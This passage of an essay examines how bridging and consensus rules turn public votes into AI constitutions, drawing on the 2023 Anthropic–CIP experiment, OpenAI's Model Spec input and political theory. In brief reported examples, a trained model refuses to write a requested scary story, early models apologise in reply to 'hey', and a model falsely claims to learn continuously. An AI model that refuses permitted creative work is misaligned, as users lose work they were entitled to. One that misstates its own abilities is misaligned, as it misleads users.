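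Li and colleagues also describe Community Notes as a possible foundation for AI that reflects many people's values. A general chatbot trained this way might have no written list of principles. Under Constitutional AI, a participant can at least read the list and notice a missing statement. But with community feedback, a value that lacked support across viewpoints would receive less reward during training, and hardly anyone outside the company could tell.

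### Using the model to choose AI principles

None of the public input processes for AI described so far chose its principles with the Community Notes model. The closest case is Konya and colleagues' project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, which used an adapted version of the model but was not about AI.

An organizer could try the method on the public 2023 votes by counting agreement as 1, a pass as 0.5 and disagreement as 0. The result might differ little from ordinary approval, because participants cast only 34 votes on average, and Andreou and Sirivianos could see two clear political camps only among raters with at least 50 ratings. The penalties would probably place many participants near the middle of the viewpoint scale. If everyone were at zero, the viewpoint term would vanish and the score would be close to ordinary approval, adjusted for leniency. Statements about values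 may separate people after fewer votes than notes do, so only a trial could show how much the scores would differ.

The leniency adjustment would also need a justification. If a participant agrees with nearly everything, the model predicts their agreement, so that agreement adds less to a statement's score. This makes sense for a rater who calls every note helpful out of habit, but less sense for a person who reads 34 proposed rules for a chatbot and sincerely supports 32 of them.

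The larger difficulty is that raters and voters answer different questions. A contributor judges whether a note gives helpful and accurate context, and researchers can partly check that judgment against facts. Wojcik and colleagues, for example, tested whether notes improved people's understanding of the posts. Political viewpoint can distort this kind of judgment, so there is good reason to separate it from the score. Someone who votes on "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities" is stating a value, and their viewpoint is a large part of what the organizer wants to learn. Removing that viewpoint leaves a possibly useful measure of how widely acceptable the statement is, but not a more accurate measure of whether the AI should follow it.

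The difference is not absolute, because whether a note is helpful also depends on its tone and on what a reader thinks matters, and a statement about AI may rest on a factual claim, such as whether refusing a request would prevent harm. But researchers can later find out whether a note that X withheld was right, as DiResta could with the Los Angeles vote count, while no later check can show whether a rule was wrong to keep a contested value from becoming a principle.

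## What the rule did in real processes

The 2023 experiment by Anthropic and CIP shows unusually clearly how an aggregation rule turns votes into AI principles, because the organizers published both the votes and the resulting list. The 1,002 participants cast 38,252 votes, and Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The organizers ranked the 275 moderated statements by group-aware consensus and worked down the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, which put the cut-off score at 0.723. After merging, they had 75 principles.

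Until the launch, Huang and colleagues were still debating whether to run the vote on All Our Ideas, a platform that shows people two statements at a time and asks which they prefer. They had built a prototype, which they abandoned at the last minute. Polis's formula counts agreements and disagreements, so it could not have scored those votes. The researchers chose Polis because both organizations had already worked with its team, so their use of a bridging score resulted partly from existing working relationships.

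### The score and the cut-off

Scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with an average of 0.64. Huang and colleagues do not report how many statements reached the cut-off, but they list about 72 statements that were merged into 34 principles. If each of the other 41 principles came from a single statement, about 113 of the 275 statements reached the cut-off.

A cut-off at the median score of 0.70 would have let in about 138 statements, so roughly 25 narrowly missed the list. Each of these had at least 70% approval in both groups, since the two approval rates multiply to at least 0.70. They were left out because the list was sized to match the in-house constitution, which happened to contain 95 ideas. Because voting was sparse, chance probably decided some of these cases.

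Any product above 0.5 requires a majority in both groups, so every selected statement would also have passed under simple majority support. So would the 25 that narrowly missed the cut-off and an unknown number below them. Unless one group held more than nine-tenths of the voters, all the selected statements would also have met a 75% consensus threshold. Compared with majority support, the bridging score at this cut-off only made the list shorter.

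A fairer comparison keeps the length fixed. If the organizers had ranked statements by overall approval and again stopped at 95 ideas, the list would have changed only where a statement was popular overall but weak in one group. There may not have been many of these. Huang and colleagues calculated a polarization index for each statement:

index = 1 − |share who agree − share who disagree|

The index runs from 0, when everyone is on the same side, to 1, when the two sides are equal. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points, such as 83% agreeing, 8% disagreeing and 9% passing. With so little disagreement, the two lists would probably have shared most of their statements and differed only near the cut-off, so the cut-off probably mattered more than the choice of score. Only a recount of the published votes under several rules would settle this.

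Huang and colleagues take the low polarization as a sign that public participation in AI might cross partisan divides. The statements give some reason for doubt, because few people will vote against "AI should be respectful". Huang and colleagues concede that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to carry it out. A vote on short, general statements cannot detect that disagreement.

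The first public account of the experiment also made the rule sound simpler than it was. The threshold applied to the product of the two groups' shares, and it was set wherever the 95th idea fell. But Huang and colleagues wrote that they had kept all the statements that "passed a threshold of consensus within both groups", which suggests a fixed pass mark that each group had to meet.

### What fell off the list

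Huang and colleagues give examples of statements that failed for two reasons. Four had low overall agreement: that AI should have emotion, should not give advice, should be an ordained minister, and should not be trained on the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. A majority rule would presumably have rejected these as well. Two others failed because they lacked consensus across the opinion groups. One put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other put personal responsibility and individual liberty above collective welfare.

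This pair is the best evidence of the bridging score at work, although the paper does not report the votes. The statements are nearly opposites, so at most one could have won a majority unless many participants agreed with both. A majority rule would then have either adopted the statement with more support or rejected both, as the bridging score did. Because both failed, the question was left to the default.

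Both statements were among the eight seeds that the organizers had tagged as potentially controversial. The table compares each of the eight with the closest of the 75 principles.

| Seed statement, shortened | Closest principle on the final list | What the principle lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Never endorse conspiracy theories | Least endorse misinformation or expand on conspiracy theories | Nothing important |
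| Respect non-Western perspectives | Accept people of all races, religions and backgrounds | Any mention of non-Western views |
| Prioritize the needs of marginalized communities | Be accessible to people with disabilities | Priority, and every other group |
| Rectify historical injustices and systemic biases | Avoid racism, sexism and discrimination | Any duty to correct past wrongs |
| Protect free speech, even when content may be harmful | Go along with the conversation "without filter" | Any mention of harmful content |
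| Put the common good above individual rights | Encourage the common good | The ranking |
| Put individual liberty above collective welfare | Respect human autonomy | The ranking |
| Support democracy | None | Everything |

Only the statement about conspiracy theories has a real counterpart. Even that principle may have come from a participant, since its wording differs from the seed's.

In the two rows about the common good and liberty, both sides' values made the list, but neither side's claim that its value should come first did. Participants wrote the statements behind those principles, including "The AI must respect human autonomy", and both opinion groups approved them. Almost none of the 75 principles rank one good above another. The list includes principles that favor the "least toxic" responses and principles that favor responses that go along with the user without a filter.

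The other 13 seeds did much better. Nine appear among the 75 almost unchanged, including those against cruelty, threats and racist remarks. Two more, on political balance and on not posing as human, have close counterparts there. The only two that disappeared were that the AI should be obedient to the user and that it should not act as if it were giving official professional advice.

The difference between nine out of 13 and one out of eight is large, but it is weak evidence about the rule. The organizers assigned the tags before anyone voted, partly to make sure the seeds covered a range of views, and a statement they expected to be controversial may have been unpopular overall. The paper does not explain how six of the eight fared. A recount would separate the statements that most people rejected from those that only one group rejected.

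Anthropic's side-by-side comparison shows that its in-house constitution had four principles about avoiding offense to people from non-Western or less industrialized cultures, and three about medical, legal and financial advice. The public constitution has none on either subject. The counting method may not explain much of either loss. Every voter was a US adult, and no formula can give weight to people outside the sample. The choice of who votes may matter as much as the choice of rule, and it probably mattered more for the principles about other cultures.

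The cut-off also let in principles that would be hard for any grader to apply. The final list includes instructions to choose the response that "has the most good qualities", the one that is "most acceptable", and the one with "the least jealousy towards humans". These took up places in a list limited to 95 ideas, while about 25 other statements with solid support in both groups fell just below the cut-off.

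### How the trained model behaved

Anthropic trained two small models, each the size of Claude Instant, that differed only in their constitution. The Public model followed the 75 principles and the Standard model followed the 58 in-house principles. Nobody trained a third model on the principles a different aggregation rule would have produced. The experiment therefore compared public input with employees' choices and cannot isolate the effect of the aggregation rule.

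The models were about equally capable. Huang and colleagues report that the Public model scored 72.3% on a broad test of knowledge and 85.6% on grade-school math, compared with 72.4% and 85.2% for the Standard model. They also asked people to talk to two models at once and pick the better response, with 500 comparisons per pair, and converted the results into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. The models were level on helpfulness, but the Standard model scored 22 on harmlessness and the Public model 0, with a margin of error of 8.9 on each. That gap means the Standard model would win about 53% of direct comparisons. The paper calls the difference only just significant, while the earlier public account reported no significant difference.

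The clearest change was in social bias, which the researchers tested by leaving out the information needed to answer a question and checking whether the model fell back on a stereotype. The Public model was less biased than the Standard model in all nine categories, including race, religion and age. The difference was especially large for disability, which Huang and colleagues tentatively attribute to the principle on accessibility. Participants had submitted three statements asking for AI that suits people with disabilities, and all three cleared the cut-off. A bridging score can evidently admit a statement on behalf of a minority if everyone else is willing to support it.

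The test of political opinions compares a model's answers to survey questions with those of different groups of Americans. Both models matched liberals better than conservatives. Although the process behind the Public model was meant to bring it closer to the public, it matched every group, from very conservative to very liberal, less well than the Standard model did, by 2 to 3 percentage points.

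Huang and colleagues think this happened because the Public model declined to answer more often, while people who fill in surveys rarely decline. The model probably declined more because much of its list of principles is about impartiality. If so, the result fits what participants asked for, since a chatbot can avoid taking sides only by sounding less like them. The bridging score was not necessarily responsible, because the impartiality principles would also have passed under majority support. Majority support might have added some principles that do take a side.

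The sample conversations show that widely approved principles can have drawbacks that nobody voted on. When a researcher asked for a very scary story about death, the Standard model wrote one and the Public model refused. The public list includes a principle favoring the "least scary" response. When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model answered "Absolutely!" and claimed to learn continuously, in line with a principle about learning from mistakes. The Standard model correctly replied that it could not. However, the Public model explained why the moon landings were real, while the Standard model said that it had no view. Two of the researchers wrote prompts to bring out such differences, so the examples show possible effects but not their frequency.

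The weight given to harmlessness data in training may have affected the models' behavior as much as any principle. The first versions of both models were so cautious that they answered "hey" with an apology for earlier harmful responses. Huang and colleagues traced this to the large share of training data about harmlessness and reduced its weight. They write that the weighting mattered far more than they had expected. Participants had no say in the weighting, and no counting rule would have changed that.

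### A final vote on Remesh and an internal review at OpenAI

Konya and colleagues' 2023 project on Remesh, which used the minimum rule, added a step that the Anthropic and CIP process lacked. A language model drafted guidelines from high-scoring statements, experts and members of the public revised them, and the public then voted on the finished text. Support for the three sets of guidelines ranged from 75% to 81% overall and was at least 70% in every demographic group the researchers checked.

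A final vote tests the drafting and everything else that happened after the counting, but it is a weak test of the counting itself. People who approve a set of guidelines on vaccine information are comparing it with having no guidelines, or with whatever they imagine the alternative to be. They do not see the clauses that a different rule would have produced, so an organizer who offers a single text for approval keeps most of its power over the agenda. Huang and colleagues describe no final vote on the 75 principles.

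OpenAI published no formula for turning votes into a list in its 2025 exercise. Its staff picked prompts for which the ideal response was a matter of opinion. For each prompt, participants saw four responses, three generated to cover different realistic views and one from GPT-4o. Each participant ranked the responses to between 5 and 20 prompts and explained the rankings in writing. To find out where the public differed from the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same responses according to the Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

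The researchers then tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposed changes. In the automated version, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the Spec, and kept those that brought the Spec-based rankings closer to the participants'. As OpenAI describes it, this measure of agreement pools all participants without dividing them into groups. That makes it closer to majority support than to a bridging rule, because a change most people liked could raise average agreement even if a minority strongly objected.

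In the other version, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked whether participants' written reasons supported or contradicted them. The researcher noticed some things the automated version missed, for example that participants would want a chatbot to recognize indirect signs of suicidal intent. But reading everything by hand will not work with many more participants, and a different researcher might have noticed different things. Neither version required a minimum share of support for a proposal.

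OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and rejected or postponed some that had considerable backing. Many participants wanted the models to write more tailored political content, but OpenAI did not adopt this because of the risk of large-scale political targeting of individuals. A large share also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, and the company deferred the change until it had done more work on safeguards. It did adopt a clarification that the models may write political content for a broad audience about any politician or party, as long as the content does not manipulate in ways that exploit a particular group or person.

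There is a reasonable case for these refusals. The news site LLMBase points out that people who rank responses for a few minutes may not fully weigh safety. Someone judging one persuasive message cannot see what a million of them would do, and OpenAI lists this among the limits of its method. But the same argument can justify overriding almost any public preference, and OpenAI alone decided when it applied, after it knew what participants wanted. OpenAI was also less likely to accept a proposal the higher the rule stood in the Spec's order of authority, so the most important parts of the Spec were the least open to change.

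Contested values fared much as they had in 2023, though no formula excluded them. OpenAI focused on preferences that participants shared and left their disagreements for future research. Where the public was divided, the existing text stayed in force. OpenAI says in *Our approach to the Model Spec* that it is still investing in this kind of public feedback.

### Measuring consensus without a vote

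Some researchers want to skip the voting, because reading and judging statements takes time and the potential public runs to millions. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) proposes Grounded Constitutional AI, which builds a constitution from what people have already written. Half of the principles come from the reasons people gave for preferring one chatbot response to another, and half come from a survey in which people described, in their own words, how an AI should behave.

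A language model first splits each survey answer into separate principles. One respondent's wish for an AI that is friendly, avoids vile responses and remembers past conversations became three principles. Software converts each principle into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that principles with similar meanings lie close together, and then groups nearby principles into clusters. A language model summarizes the five most central members of each cluster as one candidate principle.

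To rank the candidates, the method measures how tightly each cluster is packed:

score = average of (distance from the cluster's center)²

The clusters with the lowest scores win. Suppose one cluster has three members at distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2 from its center, and another has three at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. Their scores are 0.02 and 0.17, so the first cluster ranks higher. Bell and colleagues treat closeness to the center as a "soft proxy for consensus".

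The rule is very soft. The score is an average, so the number of people in the cluster does not affect it. Three respondents who use nearly the same words can outrank 200 who make a similar point in different ways. Opposition does not count either, because respondents never get to see a principle and reject it. If 30 people write that an AI should never discuss religion and everyone else would object, those objections are recorded only if the objectors happened to raise the subject themselves. In voting terms, the method records agreements but cannot record disagreements or passes.

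Before the final ranking, Bell and colleagues used a clustering method meant to keep different value groups represented, including small ones, by giving each sufficiently large set of similar answers its own cluster. But the ranking takes only the top few clusters. In their test, the constitution had ten principles, five from each source, so most of the clusters could not reach the list.

In a survey, 51 people compared the resulting constitution with one from an older method that uses only people's choices between responses and not their reasons. For governing AI across the US population, 40 preferred the new constitution, 10 preferred the old one, and one had no preference. This is good evidence that people want principles about honesty and fairness as well as style, since the old constitution was almost entirely about clear and detailed writing. The survey does not show whether tight clusters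 identify what people agree on, because it did not compare the ranking with any other way of choosing from the same candidates.

But when another 50 people rated the principles one at a time, they showed no significant preference between principles from the two lists, either for their own use or for governing AI. Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts. This is a problem for every rule that scores statements separately, including bridging rules. Each principle on a list may deserve its high score even if the list neglects something important, and voters who see one statement at a time cannot point this out.

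Bell and colleagues warn against reading their scores as support from stakeholders, who have never seen the principles. They recommend that developers discuss and ratify any such constitution with the people it affects before using it.

### Ten ways to write one statement

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compares the results of several selection methods run on the same opinions, which come from a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of their users. Each agent interviews its user, writes an opinion for them, proposes statements that the whole group might accept, and ranks everyone's proposals. The website then picks a single winner with the Schulze method, which compares every pair of statements by how many agents rank one above the other and can find a winner even when the comparisons form a cycle.

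For each of ten deliberations, the researchers produced ten consensus statements, each with a different method. Two AI judges, one from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, then scored the statements. Representativeness is the share of agents whose user, in the judge's opinion, would prefer the statement to one that a language model wrote in a single attempt. The single-attempt statement scores 0.50 by definition. Actionability, on a scale from 1 to 5, measures how easily an official could turn the statement into policy. The table shows five of the ten methods, with the OpenAI judge's score first.

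| How the statement was chosen | Representativeness | Actionability |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, Schulze method | 0.62 / 0.93 | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| Same rankings, Bradley–Terry model | 0.57 / 0.88 | 2.3 / 1.6 |
| One model writes 15 candidates, agents rank them, Bradley–Terry model | 0.24 / 0.36 | 2.3 / 1.8 |
| One model writes a statement, basic instructions | 0.50 / 0.50 | 1.8 / 1.4 |
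| One model writes a statement, told to be specific | 0.26 / 0.87 | 3.9 / 2.9 |

The first two rows differ only in the aggregation rule. The Bradley–Terry model, which estimates a strength for each statement from its wins and losses against the others, gave almost the same scores as the Schulze method. The second and third rows both use the Bradley–Terry model but differ in where the statements came from, and representativeness fell by more than half. Changing the instructions to the writer roughly doubled actionability. In this comparison, the rule for counting rankings mattered much less than who wrote the options and what they were told to write.

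This evidence applies only partly to AI principles. Both rules count all the agents together and ignore groups, so they differ from each other much less than majority support differs from a bridging rule. The sample was small, and the two judges sometimes disagreed sharply (see the last row). AI agents also did the ranking, and their opinions on this website tended to be more uniform than those their users gave in interviews on the topic. Even so, the result fits the 2023 experiment, where the content of the pool and the length of the list seem to have mattered more than the formula.

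No method did best on both measures. Low and colleagues explain that a statement every agent recognizes as its own has to stay close to what all of them already share, which makes it generic. If it names an actor or a deadline, some agents no longer recognize it as their own. The same pressure may have affected the 2023 list, with its "most acceptable" response. The earlier study of ambiguity on Polis found no reliable link between vague wording and bridging scores, but a statement can be generic without being vague.

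The website also has a less visible counting rule. When an agent proposes a new statement, the software places it in the middle of every earlier agent's ranking and recalculates the winner. Agents can move it later, but the researchers found only one recorded ranking per agent in each deliberation, and more than 90% of users had never revised an opinion their agent had submitted. A late statement may therefore have won or lost on positions that no person or agent had chosen.

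## Does rewarding cross-group agreement shut out minority and contested values?

In the 2023 experiment, two opposing statements about liberty and the common good both failed for lack of agreement between the opinion groups. A critic of bridging rules could build a general charge on cases like this:

1. A bridging score falls when any group withholds agreement.
2. Many minority values and contested values lack agreement across groups.
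3. A bridging rule therefore leaves them off the list of principles.
4. The AI still has to do something when those subjects come up, so a default that nobody voted on decides what it does.

Bridging rules are designed to give a value a lower score when a group doesn't agree with it. Contested values lack broad agreement by definition, because a large share of people oppose them. But a bridging rule is the reason a value is missing only if some other reasonable rule would have included it, so testing for exclusion requires comparing the results of different rules.

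### Four values under three rules

Suppose 1,000 people vote on every statement and the software finds three opinion groups. Groups A and B, with 450 and 400 members, disagree about politics. Most of the 150 people in group C belong to one religious minority. The organizer counts passes as full votes, as Polis does.

| Statement | Kind of value | A | B | C | Overall | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
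| The AI should put individual liberty above the common good | Splits people evenly | 90% | 15% | 30% | 51.0% | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| The AI should refuse to joke about religion | Minority value that others oppose | 10% | 10% | 90% | 22.0% | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| The AI should allow for religious fasting days when it plans meals | Minority value that others pass on | 8% | 8% | 90% | 20.3% | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| The AI should advise people against wearing religious dress at work | Majority value hostile to a minority | 90% | 85% | 4% | 75.1% | 0.03 | 0.04 |

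Both bridging rules reject all four statements at any cut-off above 0.15. Majority support selects the statements on liberty and religious dress. A 75% consensus threshold selects only the one on religious dress.

A bridging rule does shut out the statement on liberty, leaving the matter to the default, whereas majority support would adopt it. But the margin is 510 people to 490, and with only about 120 votes per statement, as in 2023, chance would have largely decided the result. The objection is stronger for a value that 60% of people want and 40% reject. Majority support would adopt it almost every time, and the 60% can fairly ask why they need the other side's agreement.

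None of the rules selects the statement on religious jokes, which 22% of voters approve. A threshold low enough to admit it would also admit almost any other statement that a fifth of people like. Only a rule that reserves part of the list for minorities could adopt it, so switching from bridging to majority support would not help group C.

Hardly anyone objects to the statement on fasting days. In A and B, 8% agree, 2% disagree and 90% pass, while in C, 90% agree and 10% pass. If the organizer drops the passes, approval rises to 80% in A, 80% in B and 100% in C. The statement then meets majority support, the 75% threshold and a minimum-rule cut-off of 0.70. Its product is 0.64, below the 2023 cut-off of 0.723, but it would have been 0.80 if the software had put A and B in one group. The statement is therefore excluded mainly because passes lower its approval. But dropping them would leave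 the decision to very few people. Only 45 members of A have an opinion on the statement, and if voting were as sparse as in 2023, about five of them would have seen it.

The statement on religious dress shows the main merit of bridging. Even a 75% threshold passes it, because group C is too small to keep total approvals below 750. A bridging rule rejects it, because 4% approval in C gives it a low score however popular it is elsewhere.

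### Power to block without power to include

A bridging rule lets a group keep a statement off the list (*blocking power*) but does not let it get a statement onto the list (*inclusion power*). The table shows both for group C.

| | Majority support | 75% threshold | Minimum rule, cut-off 0.70 | Polis score, cut-off 0.723 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members of C needed to block a statement that everyone else wants | Impossible | Impossible | 46 | 42 |
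| Allies C needs, out of 850, to include a statement that all of C wants | 351 | 600 | 595 | 722 |

Switching from majority support to the Polis score gives C a veto but doubles the number of allies it needs to pass a principle of its own. Suppose all of C and 60% of everyone else want the AI to know the major holidays of every large religion. Majority support adopts this principle with 66% approval, but both bridging rules reject it, so in cases like this bridging denies a minority a principle it wants.

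How much a group gains from being able to block principles depends on what the model does without them. Suppose the model already advises people against religious dress because its training text is full of conventional advice about job interviews. Group C then needs a new principle that tells the AI to stop, and either A or B can prevent its adoption by withholding agreement. The formula that protected C from a hostile principle can now keep the hostile behavior in place. Supermajority rules have the same weakness.

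Polis also has to identify a community as a separate group before that group can block a statement. A community that makes up 2% of the population would have about 20 members in a sample of 1,002. Suppose Polis forms two groups of 500 and all 20 land in the same one. If 90% of everyone else approves the statement on religious dress and all 20 reject it, approval is 86.4% in their group and 90% in the other. The score is 0.78, and the statement becomes a principle. With 34 votes per person spread over 275 statements, only two or three of the 20 would have voted on it.

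Two large groups that disagree about taxes, schools and guns may share a prejudice against a small minority, and a bridging rule that doesn't count the minority as a separate group will reward that prejudice as common ground. An organizer who defines the groups in advance can prevent this by including the minority as one of them, but must then recruit enough of its members to measure their views.

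### Winning agreement by saying less

The surest way to raise a statement's approval is to take something out of it. To agree with a statement, a voter generally has to accept all of it, so each added detail may lose some supporters and will rarely gain any. Under the Polis score, the losses in each group multiply. Suppose two groups of 500 vote on three wordings of one idea:

| Wording | Group 1 | Group 2 | Overall | Product |
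|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be fair when it discusses politics | 96% | 95% | 95.5% | 0.91 |
| The AI should describe the main positions in a political dispute | 90% | 84% | 87.0% | 0.76 |
| The AI should give both sides equal space even when most experts favor one | 72% | 38% | 55.0% | 0.27 |

Majority support adopts all three wordings, while the Polis score with the 2023 cut-off adopts the first two. Only the third specifies what the AI should do when a user asks about a dispute in which most experts are on one side. Without it, a grader model that has to pick the "fairer" of two responses during training must decide this for itself, and the developer's other choices determine the result, so a vague principle may work much like a default even though it looks like a public decision.

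*Bridging Algorithms as Practical Tools for Depolarisation*, published by the Catalan peace institute ICIP, describes a familiar diplomatic move in which parties who cannot agree on how to divide benefits and burdens agree to divide them "fairly", or agree on a procedure for discussing it later. This can keep a negotiation alive, but somebody eventually has to resolve the dispute. ICIP finds some of this vagueness in the process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders, where a few of the highest-scoring values and visions for the future were quite abstract. The same process also produced five demands to world leaders, each with more than 90% support on both sides. The participants already worked for peace, so the general public might not reach such agreement.

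The argument that bridging rules favor vague statements is stronger than the evidence for it. The study of four Polis conversations described earlier found no reliable link between ambiguity and bridging scores. But its participants wrote their own statements about many different things, so it is weak evidence of what happens when someone softens one statement to win votes. *Beyond Majority*, an MIT thesis, comes closer to testing this. Its language models used survey data to predict how different groups would respond to a policy proposition, then searched for rewrites that would raise agreement and narrow the gaps between groups without changing the intent. The chosen rewrite raised the simulated agreement, but the simulation had matched real opinion poorly. A survey of real people found 58.1% agreement with a proposition but did not include an original version for comparison. It remains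 unknown how many votes a careful rewording can gain and how much meaning it loses.

### Controversial topics on Facebook

The largest test of whether bridging pushes controversial subjects aside comes from social media. In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues studied 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They examined a ranking that places links higher when people who normally disagree both value them. A simple version could raise the quality of the websites at the top, but it could also push down links about controversial topics.

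"Censors" in the title is a strong word for ranking a link lower, since users can still scroll down or search for it. The word fits a constitution better, because a statement that falls below the cut-off has no effect on training.

Milli and colleagues suggest making the ranking topic-aware if it needs to represent a range of topics. For AI principles, this could mean comparing statements only with others on the same subject. Suppose the list has room for four principles and the pool contains four statements about good manners, scoring 0.85 to 0.92, and four about political speech, scoring 0.35 to 0.60. A single ranking would select all four statements on manners, while a ranking by topic, with two places each, would select the top two from each subject. The top statement on political speech may be quite acceptable to both sides, because a score of 0.60 with two equally supportive groups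 means about 77% approval in each. But the organizer would also have to define the topics and decide how many places each one gets.

A later field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), tried something similar with 9,386 users of Facebook, X and Reddit for six months around the 2024 US election. A browser extension gave participants either their normal feeds or one of five altered versions. For 1,433 of them, it replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would find valuable. These participants still saw political posts, but the political content could differ from what it replaced.

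On its own, this version had no statistically significant effect on hostility between the parties, and it reduced the time people spent on X. Across all five versions, the gap between how warmly people felt toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. The reported outcomes are attitudes and platform use, so they don't show which subjects people stopped seeing.

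The low share of election notes that appear on Community Notes fits the finding about controversial topics. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking across languages, adds that bridging does not address bias by omission. Someone who sees a post without a note cannot tell whether raters found the post accurate or could not agree about it. Similarly, a reader of a published constitution cannot tell whether a missing value lacked cross-group agreement or was never proposed.

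### What governs the AI when a value fails

The charge's last step, that a default nobody voted on takes over, is sometimes wrong. A list may leave out every contested value on a subject and still include a general principle that covers that subject. The public's 2023 list has no principle on whether liberty outranks the common good, but it includes principles on impartiality, which a grader could apply to a question about either. Participants did vote on how the AI should handle such questions, although they did not settle them.

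Where no such principle applies, the default is rarely neutral. For *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers on 20 disputed issues, including abortion, gun control and immigration. The prompts came from Reddit posts, some neutral and some angry. Participants first gave their position on an issue, then read one answer without knowing which model had written it.

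With minimal instructions, GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama all gave answers that got higher approval from people on the liberal side of the issues than from people on the conservative side. GPT had the largest gap, with average approval of 0.72 against 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1. Grok's answers leaned liberal on some issues and conservative on others. On a few issues, such as school vouchers, most models' answers got higher approval from conservatives. Newer versions have since replaced most of these models, so the leanings may have changed.

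Defaults like these may affect what people think. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an early 2024 experiment in which talking about politics with several chatbots made people of all political orientations more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden, by up to two percentage points. The chatbots' instructions didn't ask them to persuade anyone, but did ask them to include their own views.

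According to Stray and colleagues, OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic all test their models for political neutrality, but the tests are proprietary, cover only the US liberal-conservative divide, and do not include people's judgments of the answers. When a bridging rule leaves a contested value out of the AI's principles, this internal testing is likely to shape the AI's behavior on that subject instead.

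### The case for leaving contested values out

Defenders of bridging can accept most of this and still support the rule, because a principle applies to everyone who uses the model. In the liberty example, selecting by majority support would train the AI on a value that 490 of 1,000 people did not approve, and they would encounter it whenever it affected an answer. Leaving the value out would disappoint the other 510, but the AI would not promote the opposing view as long as its default did not lean that way.

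Rawls made a philosophical version of this argument in *Political Liberalism* (1993). He argued that people with incompatible religions and philosophies need an *overlapping consensus* to live under the same institutions, in which everyone endorses the same basic political principles for reasons drawn from their own outlook. A devout person may support freedom of conscience because they think forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because they think no church should hold power over anyone. A bridging rule is meant to find the same kind of statement, since it requires people with different outlooks to agree, but they don't have to agree for the same reasons.

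The comparison with Rawls has limits. He wanted an overlapping consensus on constitutional basics, such as fundamental rights, and expected citizens to settle most other questions by ordinary voting. He also wanted people to endorse the principles on moral grounds, but people may click "agree" out of conviction, politeness or boredom. The comparison therefore best suits a short list of basic principles, on matters such as honesty and cruelty, and gives less support to a rule that determines everything the public may say about AI behavior.

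Other defenses rest on the idea that someone else, such as the user, is better placed to decide. A user can ask for an answer from a religious or socialist point of view, and a principle that settled the matter for everybody would make that harder. Leaving the choice to users works well for tone and perspective, but badly for people who don't know that the default is slanted or never think to change it. People also can't control how the AI treats them when someone else is using it, for example to get help mocking their religion.

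Contested questions could also be left to a legislature, which can hold hearings and listen to minorities, and which voters can replace. But the AI will answer questions about abortion whether or not a legislature has acted, and few laws will ever specify how a chatbot should describe the subject. Leaving a question to users or lawmakers is a good reason to omit it from the AI's principles only if one of them can settle it, because otherwise the developer will.

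Advocates of bridging do not want people to stop disagreeing either. A policy brief from Harvard's Ash Center argues that platforms now reward division with attention, and presents bridging as a counterweight, including on divisive topics. ICIP adds that showing people what they have in common corrects an error, since people in polarized places tend to think the other side is more extreme than it is. That is a reason to publish the common ground, but it does not show that an AI should be trained on common ground alone.

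### Mouffe and Young against consensus

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe distrusts consensus as a democratic ideal. In *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* (2000), she argues that values conflict in ways that no discussion can resolve, so every consensus is a temporary settlement backed by power and "always entails some form of exclusion". In her view, no procedure is purely neutral, because every procedure carries ethical commitments. Anyone who closes a discussion has excluded some possibilities and should take responsibility for that instead of using general rules as an excuse.

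An organizer who explains a missing value by pointing to the formula still chose that formula, which leaves the AI with no position rather than a contested one. That choice is itself a contested value judgment, because some people hold that an AI with no position on an injustice has taken the wrong side.

The critique fits less well in other respects. Its main target is the hope of Rawls and the philosopher Jürgen Habermas that reasoning under fair conditions can produce a rational consensus. A bridging score counts votes from people who may never have spoken to each other, and it isn't meant to produce that kind of consensus. Mouffe also accepts that a democracy needs some agreement, such as on liberty and equality, but expects it to be a "conflictual consensus" in which people keep disputing what those words mean. The 2023 list looks rather like this, since it affirms both human autonomy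 and the common good without ranking them. But Mouffe wants citizens to continue the dispute in public, whereas in Constitutional AI a grader model settles it one comparison at a time.

Electra's *agonistic democracy and populism*, a later statement of Mouffe's position, adds that citizens must be able to choose between real alternatives. For AI, that might mean several models with openly different constitutions. This would let contested values be represented, but each political camp might end up with its own source of information.

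In *Social Difference as a Political Resource*, Iris Marion Young, another political theorist, criticizes the idea that citizens should put aside their local loyalties and affiliations and look for what they share. As the title suggests, she sees a group's particular experience as a resource for public discussion, because others can learn from it. An appeal to the common good can also favor people whose experience is already treated as normal.

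The statement on fasting days is an example. Group C knows something about meal planning that A and B have no reason to think about, so A and B pass. A bridging rule counts those passes as a lack of agreement, even though they reflect a lack of knowledge. Yet people can support a need they don't share once someone explains it clearly, as the 2023 participants did with the statements on disability.

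Young also raised several challenges to deliberative democracy on behalf of activists, who may suspect that even formally open discussions favor the privileged. Talisse (2005), in *Deliberativist responses to activist challenges*, defends a version of deliberative democracy against these challenges and challenges the activists in return. If a minority boycotts a public input process, the organizer will still count the remaining votes, and the minority loses even its power to block.

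### Equal approval instead of silence

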